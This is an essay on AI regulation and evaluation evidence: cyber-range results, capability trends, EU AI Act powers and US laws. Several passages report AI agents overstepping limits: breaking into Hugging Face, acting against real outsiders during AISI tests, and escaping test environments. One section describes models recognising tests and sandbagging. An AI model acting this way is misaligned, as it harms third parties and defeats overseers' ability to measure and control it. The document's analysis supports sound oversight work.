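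AISI also spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted weakness. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

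| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
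| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished 11 of 11 attempts, not counting one that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 attempts |

Researchers can no longer use Zero Energy to distinguish between the best models or track their progress. But for a regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network like this one, 12 successes in 12 attempts is about as clear as test evidence can be.

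### How fast the best models change

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for even half as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the end of June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. A three-month test of the leading model would therefore usually end after another model had overtaken it.

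Tests go out of date more slowly than this turnover suggests, because people keep using a model after it loses the lead, and a new leader may be only slightly better, or no better at the dangerous task. AISI measures performance on the dangerous task more directly with a "time horizon", the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

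In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. Even if the horizon doubled only every 4.7 months, it would grow from 16 minutes to about 39 minutes in six months and about nine hours in two years. AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction, and it is not a reliable guide to the next two years. But the Environmental Protection Agency needed at least two years to write a single rule requiring tests of a chemical, and a regulator that worked at that pace would be writing rules for models that hardly anyone still used.

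The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the cyber capabilities of current models follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. A developer might cite this to reassure a worried official, but it would also help an official who wanted to act on old results, because steady progress makes it easier to predict what the next model can do.

#### Building a test and running one

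Evaluations take much less time than rulemaking, and most of that time can go into building them. Zero Energy took five months to build, but AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it between November 10 and 13, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI published the results less than three weeks later.

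The regulator in the running example should therefore ask why the independent laboratory needs three months. If a suitable test exists and the developer grants access, results might arrive within a few weeks, before the model has changed much. If the laboratory has to design a new test, it may need more than three months, and the model may be out of date before the test is ready. A government that pays for good tests before it suspects any particular model can avoid much of the delay that is a serious drawback of a duty to commission evaluations.

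Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That is sensible advice for a company deciding how well to protect its network. A regulator can be more selective about old evaluations, because the value of each one depends on whether the model passed or failed.

### Judging a model by its predecessor

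If an older model could carry out an attack, a stronger successor from the same developer probably can too. Developers try to make each model better at programming and at long tasks, and hacking requires both. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6 Astra had, and for less than the older model's median cost of $429. A regulator that inferred the newer model's ability from the older one's would have been right, but would have overestimated the cost of an attack.

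An older model's failure is much weaker evidence about the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release about two months later, in September, solved it in every run it completed.

In legal and political disputes, a developer may object that six-month-old tests of a predecessor are too old to justify restricting a new model. If the predecessor showed the dangerous ability in those tests, their age does little to weaken them as evidence. Age is a serious problem when the predecessor did not show the ability, but mainly for someone citing the tests as proof that the new model is safe.

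A failed test is more informative if it shows how far the model got. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so a pass-or-fail report would have scored it zero. But it completed half the steps on average, so a modest improvement might have been enough to finish the attack. A regulator that has only a pass-or-fail result for an old model should ask the testers how far the model got. They can often answer from their records without rerunning the test.

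#### When the inference fails

A model's success on a test is weaker evidence that its successor would also succeed if the successor is a smaller, cheaper model, or if the developer has removed dangerous material from its training data. This inference does not apply to safeguards, because a developer may repair a weakness in an afternoon or introduce a new one with the next update. A successful jailbreak of last month's model is therefore weak evidence about this month's.

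On June 11, 2026, the day before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It described Mythos 5, released two days earlier, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Officials could therefore have learned a good deal about what Mythos 5 could do by reading about its predecessor. But they needed a new test, though probably a short one, to judge whether the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious, because Fable's guardrails were new.

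Regulators may also want to compare models from different companies. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which put it four months behind the best closed models. On the longer cyber ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, which put it seven months behind. A regulator that saw only the narrow-task results would have overestimated how well GLM-5.2 could carry out a long attack.

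The delay between closed and open models gives governments some warning. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, they can expect an open model to have it within months, and nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models comparable to the two Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security. This forecast is based on a recent trend, and the gap could widen again. It is still a stronger reason to start preparing than an open model's current inability to solve Zero Energy is a reason to wait.

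### A careful trial of last year's models

A cyber range tests a model on its own, but some dangers depend on whether a person can use the model's help, which is slow to test. The largest public experiment on novices in biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were mostly brief or had no more than ten participants. This one had 153 novices, who worked in a real laboratory on a series of procedures from dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

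The models did not appear to help novices complete the whole series. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without. Each group had about 76 people, so this is a difference between four people and five.

However, so few people finished that the result is compatible with a wide range of effects. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to about seven points higher. The models could have doubled the completion rate, to roughly 13%, or reduced it, without the trial detecting the change. The trial does count against a very large effect, such as an increase from 6.6% to 25%.

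A bigger trial could narrow the range. Researchers would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Recruiting and supervising them would take longer and cost more, and developers would release new models in the meantime, so the evidence would be less current by the time it was more certain.

The models in the trial were already at least six months old when the results came out in February 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared since. A developer that cited the trial in December 2026 to defend a new model would be relying on an old failure to find an effect, the kind of result that becomes outdated fastest.

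But the trial can still help officials interpret quicker written tests, even after the models it studied are obsolete. It tested whether models that do well on written tests, as o3 did in virology, help beginners in the laboratory as much as their scores suggest, and Hong and colleagues give regulators a reason to doubt that they do. If a new model's score on a written test is the only evidence that it would help beginners make a pathogen, the regulator has weak grounds for a ban but good grounds to demand the developer's own studies of beginners.

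### What a new test can miss

A new test will at least concern the right model, but it can still produce a false negative by missing a dangerous ability that the model has. Three common causes are tests with too few long tasks, testers who give the model too little support, and models that recognise the test. A new test is therefore not always better than an old one, though people who demand new evidence usually assume it is.

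#### Too few long tasks

Serious cyberattacks can take experts days or weeks, but long tasks are expensive to build and to time. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work more broadly, has a similar problem. METR said in May 2026, on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so the true figure could have been 16 hours or 60.

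Testers who use only a few tasks can easily miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each of six long tasks, and the testers give it one attempt at each. It will fail all six about a quarter of the time. An attacker who could run the same model hundreds of times could still succeed, even though most attempts would fail.

The best models now have the opposite problem. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's long tasks every time, which is good evidence about eight-hour tasks but can't show how the model would do on an attack that takes a week. If a law set its threshold at a week-long attack, AISI's narrow suite could never show that a model had crossed it, and a regulator that treated the lack of such a result as reassurance would miss every model that had. The regulator would need a longer test or a threshold that existing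 tests can measure.

#### Too little to work with

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and testers decide how many it may use. When it estimates time horizons, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task. With this limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 completed the sixth on every attempt too, so the limit alone had made the model look less capable than it was.

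AISI has a good reason for its limit of 2.5 million tokens. It is measuring a trend, and if it gave new models more tokens than old ones, it could not tell how much of the progress came from the models. But the limit is a poor choice for finding the most a model can do. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit. Testers who stopped it at the limit would probably have recorded a failure every time.

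Even the larger budgets may be too small. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still getting further with each increase. Better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) and advice from a human expert would probably help too. A regulator can't test every combination, but it can ask whether the testers spent as much as a real attacker would. Most criminals could easily have afforded the Zero Energy runs, which cost a few hundred dollars per attempt.

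#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Those results are from the spring of 2025, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

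A model can recognize a test without hiding its abilities, and nobody knows how often a dangerous model would hide them. But if it did so in a quarter of tests, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of such models would catch only 60%, the level at which a clean result became useless in the earlier calculation.

A model that recognizes a test can deliberately fail to break into a network, which makes a failure less reliable evidence of what it can do. Recognition hardly affects a success, because the model can't fake finding the administrator's password. This is another reason for a regulator to put more weight on positive results. Recognition is a greater problem for tests of how a model will behave, such as whether it will attack a system without being asked to, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass.

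#### Errors in the other direction

New tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A mistake in setting up Zero Energy's router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. The simulated network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, which OpenAI had apparently disabled.

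The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about the models' skill, since they might do more with larger budgets or better tools. But the results don't show the least that criminals could do to a real company with alert staff, because the test's simplifications all made the attack easier. Haigh similarly thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but said the test did not prove that they could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

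This result would justify a regulator in requiring OpenAI to keep its cyber safeguards on for the general public, because the test shows what the models can do without them. It would not by itself justify withdrawing the public versions, since AISI did not test whether anyone could get past those safeguards.

### Evidence from events

Some evidence comes from unplanned events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI soon concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a detailed technical report.

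Developers can object to any cyber range that a simulation is not a real company, and the breach answered that objection. It was also evidence of the agents' behaviour as well as their ability, because they attacked a target outside their task. A regulator would have been foolish to ignore it while waiting for a formal test of the same agents. Yet a single event is little evidence of how often agents do this. One breach in 10,000 similar evaluations would suggest a much lower rate than one in ten. The agents in an evaluation may also lack safeguards that customers' versions have.

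Later that month, on July 28, AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Some safety filters were off and the agents had open internet access, so the figure does not apply to ordinary customers. It is still more useful than a report of harm that doesn't count the runs, because other testers can repeat the challenge and compare their results.

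This incident also shows that commissioning a new test is not always the cautious choice. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened its security. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its work. A regulator that needed one of those tests in August would have waited about two months for it to begin. Testing a dangerous model can also harm outsiders, and regulators should weigh that risk along with the delay.

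#### Attacks and repairs

Reports of real attacks have become more common, but they are hard to interpret. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That could reflect more attacks, more willingness to report them, or more people looking for signs of AI after a month of alarming news. Late that month an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not publicly identified the tools and its assessment was not a finished forensic finding.

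Even if investigators confirmed that criminals had used AI, this would not help a regulator decide about a particular model unless they could also identify the model. The NCSC also said that the recent attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but Casado might not count that as a marginal risk.

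Weaknesses that defenders disclose are also evidence of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious software weaknesses that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview's release. Anthropic had given some companies early access to the model so they could find and repair such weaknesses. Part of the increase may have come from people searching harder, but the timing supports Anthropic's claim that the model could find large numbers of weaknesses. No one had to commission an evaluation to get this evidence, because the organisations were publishing the weaknesses anyway.

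The same figures are evidence against a broad restriction, since they suggest that the model helped people make software safer. A regulator that collected only reports of attacks would miss this. Such evidence can arrive at any time, so a regulator that decides to wait three months for the laboratory should not promise to do nothing until then. If the new model is involved in a serious break-in during the second month, the regulator should be able to restrict it that week.

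## Whether AI regulators can obtain or must commission new evaluations

A regulator needs legal authority to order a test or to restrict a model before the test is finished. The European Union has the most detailed law of this kind for advanced AI. In the United States, states mostly require developers to produce the evidence, and the federal government tests models largely by agreement with the companies.

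### Four articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026. Articles 90 to 93 set out how it can go from suspecting a problem to restricting a model.

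The suspicion may come from a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, they may send the office an alert if they have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel has to describe the relevant facts, but it does not have to test the model first. The Commission may then investigate, though the alert does not oblige it to.

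The Commission can demand documents from a developer with or without an alert. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can request the records a developer must already keep and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission sets a deadline and can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. In the running example, a European regulator would use this power to get the developer's internal test results.

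*Article 92* also allows the AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and it can do this without asking for any documents first. A developer that had handed over complete records could therefore object to a compliance evaluation, but could not raise the same objection to a systemic-risk evaluation, such as a test of whether its model can attack a hospital.

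The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the developer must give evaluators, which can include the model's weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model on them. As written, these rules resolve the common complaint that outside testers get too little access to a model.

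#### An evaluation before safeguards, but not before a recall

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask a developer to comply with the general duties on matters such as documentation and copyright. It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it may ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text requires only that this be "necessary and appropriate".

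The Act therefore imposes a duty to commission an evaluation, but only for one kind of measure. In the running example, the Commission could not order new safeguards on the basis of the predecessor's results, however alarming. A test of the new model by Britain's AI Security Institute would probably not be enough either, because the evaluation must be done by the AI Office itself or by experts the Commission appointed.

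The Commission needs a new evaluation before it can make a developer add a safeguard, but not before it takes a model off the market. This seems odd, though the difference may be smaller in practice. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a developer facing a recall would argue that a safeguard would have been enough, and the Commission would have trouble answering without testing the model. The judges in the *Pfizer* antibiotics case also expected a scientific risk assessment before any preventive measure. The Commission has not publicly used its power to recall a model, so nobody knows how much evidence the courts would require.

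The Commission also has ways to shorten the wait. The Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and rerunning an existing cyber test might take a few days. A developer can offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding without an evaluation. The Commission could also try to classify a partial limit, such as selling the model only to verified customers, as a restriction on availability rather than a safeguard, though the developer would probably dispute this.

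In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs to find only that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding). This power resembles provisional measures in trade law, but it requires an apparent breach as well as a danger. A developer that had fully complied with the Act would therefore have a good defence, even if its model was dangerous. The developer might also argue that the Commission gave itself this power in a regulation that was supposed to cover only procedure.

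### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office questioned developers informally for a year before August, and the European Commission says such conversations remain its "first tool of choice". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked leading developers what access they gave outside evaluators.

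*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases". In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

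A company under a duty to disclose can hand over only what it knows. If nobody at the company noticed an incident, a second request from the Commission will not uncover it. The Commission would have to inspect the logs itself or send someone who could.

By early December the Commission had not publicly announced any evaluation under Article 92 or measure under Article 93. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three organisations and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

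The Commission could have begun investigating systemic risks in August without waiting for anyone's documents, so the law does not explain the delay. A shortage of equipment may partly explain it. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission's powers over unreleased models are also in doubt. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the official is right, the Commission will usually have to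 evaluate a model while people are already using it, and the pre-release evidence will come from the developer.

### When a similar model's results are enough

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers to evaluate each model and normally to involve independent outside evaluators, but it calls for less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one.

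A developer can do without outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model appears no riskier in that respect than an older one. The older model must have been through a full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must know it well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests relevant to the risk. The developer must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. It can also do without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

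A developer releasing a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model could often use this exception, but the developer in the running example could not if its new model were better at hacking than the last one. This distinction is sensible because an old model's failure to carry out an attack is good evidence that a weaker successor would also fail. The exception's main weakness is that the developer itself judges whether the models are similar, using quick tests that may miss abilities that appear only in long tasks.

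Under the code, a developer may cite evidence from an earlier model to show that a new one is safe, but under the Act, the Commission may not order safeguards for the new model based on such evidence. A more cautious approach would be closer to the reverse, because an earlier model's success at a dangerous task is better evidence about a new model's abilities than its failure would be.

### Who must produce evidence in the United States

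The main American laws make developers responsible for evaluations. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but gives developers less time to report incidents.

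Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who would do such work. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

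| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may also run its own evaluation | The developer before release and afterwards; the Commission mainly afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | By the time it releases a model; within 15 days of discovering most serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | From 2027; within 72 hours for safety incidents |
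| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent auditors | From 2028 |
| Federal testing agreements | Government testers, with the developer's consent | Often before release |
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | No legally enforceable date |

The federal tests take place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These agreements were voluntary and let government staff test models before and after release. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

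SB 53 does not require California to commission a study before enforcing the law, and after *Prometheus* federal agencies have no general duty to commission one either. But SB 53 does not let officials order a test or delay a release. In the running example, a California official could read the developer's report on the new model and seek a penalty if the report contained false statements about catastrophic risk, but could not use SB 53 to keep the model off the market for three months. American states have largely not given themselves the power to restrict models, so the question of whether they should test a model before restricting it has mostly not arisen.

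### What people send to federal agencies

When a federal agency plans a rule without commissioning research, much of its evidence comes from public comments. The agency must consider these, so whoever submits the most technical material might gain an advantage. Legal scholars call this information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short submissions and mass campaigns, they used language models to identify the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

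A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many at the same length, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Individuals cited the fewest. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Civil society groups and trade associations also cited significantly more legal sources than businesses, but the differences for universities and government bodies could have been due to chance.

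Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators, because businesses did not overwhelm agencies with technical literature. Businesses were also no more likely than universities or campaigners to cite their own organisation's work. Only 38 commenters, of several kinds, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The researchers note that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

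Counting citations is a poor way to measure an information advantage, though the doubt is reasonable. A developer's most valuable evidence is its unpublished test results, and a comment could describe them in detail without citing anything. The researchers also left out reports and articles that commenters attached. Their business category covers every kind of company, so it cannot show how the leading AI developers behaved. Trade associations usually speak for businesses, so a company can rely on its association to cite the law and government reports to the agency.

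The researchers also suggest that industry's sparse citations conflict with its calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delaying tactic. They did not check whether the companies that cited little were the ones making those calls. A company may also believe that the side proposing a rule should supply the evidence for it.

Even a well-sourced comment may change little. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research has found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence. Both findings could be true if agencies rarely change a rule in response to comments, but mostly listen to companies when they do.

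### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues think the AI industry's calls for evidence resemble earlier ones about tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. All three ask for better evidence before the government acts, and they are hard to tell apart.

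The exercise is effective but proves little. An opponent of the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu might have said the same thing and been right. Calls for evidence sound alike whether or not the danger is real, so a reader has to know what evidence existed at the time. By 1965 there was a great deal of evidence about smoking, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that it caused lung cancer. The evidence is thin for some dangers of AI, such as helping beginners make a pathogen.

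The tobacco companies also deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, a federal judge found in 2006. Nobody has shown that the leading AI developers have done anything comparable, and some of them publish alarming results about their own products. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos because of what it could do. But developers still choose what to publish, and Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents from the press suggests that their reports to regulators have gaps.

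Casper and colleagues also compare the two industries' influence on research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. They also cite an earlier study in which most of the academic computer scientists examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. These ties are extensive, but the measure treats someone who once won a small award the same as someone whose laboratory depends on the company. AI companies can also be expected to publish AI research, whereas tobacco companies had no similar reason to fund cancer research.

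Studies of public comments allow a more direct test. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier researchers found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters on work that was not peer-reviewed or came from sources with a conflict of interest. Another study, of comments on public health, found that industry cited its own evidence more than others did. In the AI comments, businesses cited less research but were not unusual in citing their own work. Of the businesses' citations to their own work, 64% were to papers that had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and publishing without peer review is normal in AI research.

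In one respect, regulators may depend on AI companies more than they ever did on tobacco companies. Scientists could show that smoking caused cancer by following smokers and non-smokers for years, without the tobacco companies' permission, but they need the developer to give them access to find out what an unreleased AI model can do. The tobacco comparison is therefore a weak reason to think that people who ask for more evidence about AI are insincere, but a better reason not to let a company be the only source of evidence about its own product.

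### Who should supply the evidence

A government can hire its own testers, who do not depend on developers for income and can build tests in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that this can work. But governments have to compete with AI companies for staff, and they need somewhere safe to run the tests, as the Institute learned when agents it was testing attacked outsiders. Officials also have their own interests. A ministry that wants to attract AI investment may not look hard for dangers, and one that has just restricted a model may not welcome evidence that the model is safe.

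Independent auditors cost the taxpayer less, but the company being audited often chooses and pays them. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. For the Commission's own evaluations, the rules also require it to consider an expert's contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but the people who know most about testing these models have often worked for developers, so a strict rule could leave the Commission with experts who are independent but inexperienced.

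An audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan is useful, but a company with a weak plan could pass while selling a dangerous model. A legislature that wants to know what models can do has to require tests of the models in addition to these audits.

Some experts would rather place outside evaluators within the companies. In an embedded evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could see alarming results the company had decided not to publish and start work on a model months before its release. This is probably the most useful of the proposals for a regulator worried about outdated evidence. In the running example, evaluators might already have done much of the three-month test when the question of a restriction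 came up.

But evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may adopt its views or hope for a job there. The AI Office plans to discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before they can work for the developer. Its workshop, due in January 2027, will also consider who settles disputes about access and when a developer may delay or redact a report. If the developer can block a finding, the regulator will learn little more than it would from the developer's own account. Evaluators should therefore be able to send their full findings to the regulator in confidence, even if the public sees a shorter version.

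#### The burden of proof

The last option is to make the developer prove that its model is safe, which can mean two different duties. A burden of production requires the developer to supply tests, as the EU and California already do to some extent. A burden of persuasion determines who loses if the tests are inconclusive. The developers that added safeguards after inconclusive tests in 2025 did so voluntarily, but the law would have required it if they had carried the burden of persuasion.

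A law could require the developer to show only that the chance of a dangerous hacking ability was below the 10% threshold in the earlier calculation. This would address critics' reasonable objection that nobody can prove a model is completely safe. If the regulator started from 20%, as before, a clean result would be enough if the test caught 80% of dangerous models, but not if it caught only 60%. The developer would then have a strong reason to give the testers better access, which it lacks when the regulator has to prove the danger.

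The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the regulator started from 40%, a clean result from the better test would still leave a chance of about 13%, and the developer would need a second test, preferably one using a different method. If the regulator started from 5%, the developer would not need a test. The regulator should therefore have to justify its starting estimate with evidence it already has, such as results from the model's predecessor. Otherwise it could make the burden impossible to meet by choosing a high number.

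This burden would also be heavier for small companies. OpenAI or Google could pay for two or three independent tests of each model, but a small company might have to give up a harmless product because it could not afford the tests. A law of this kind should probably cover only the largest developers, or offer the others a free government test.
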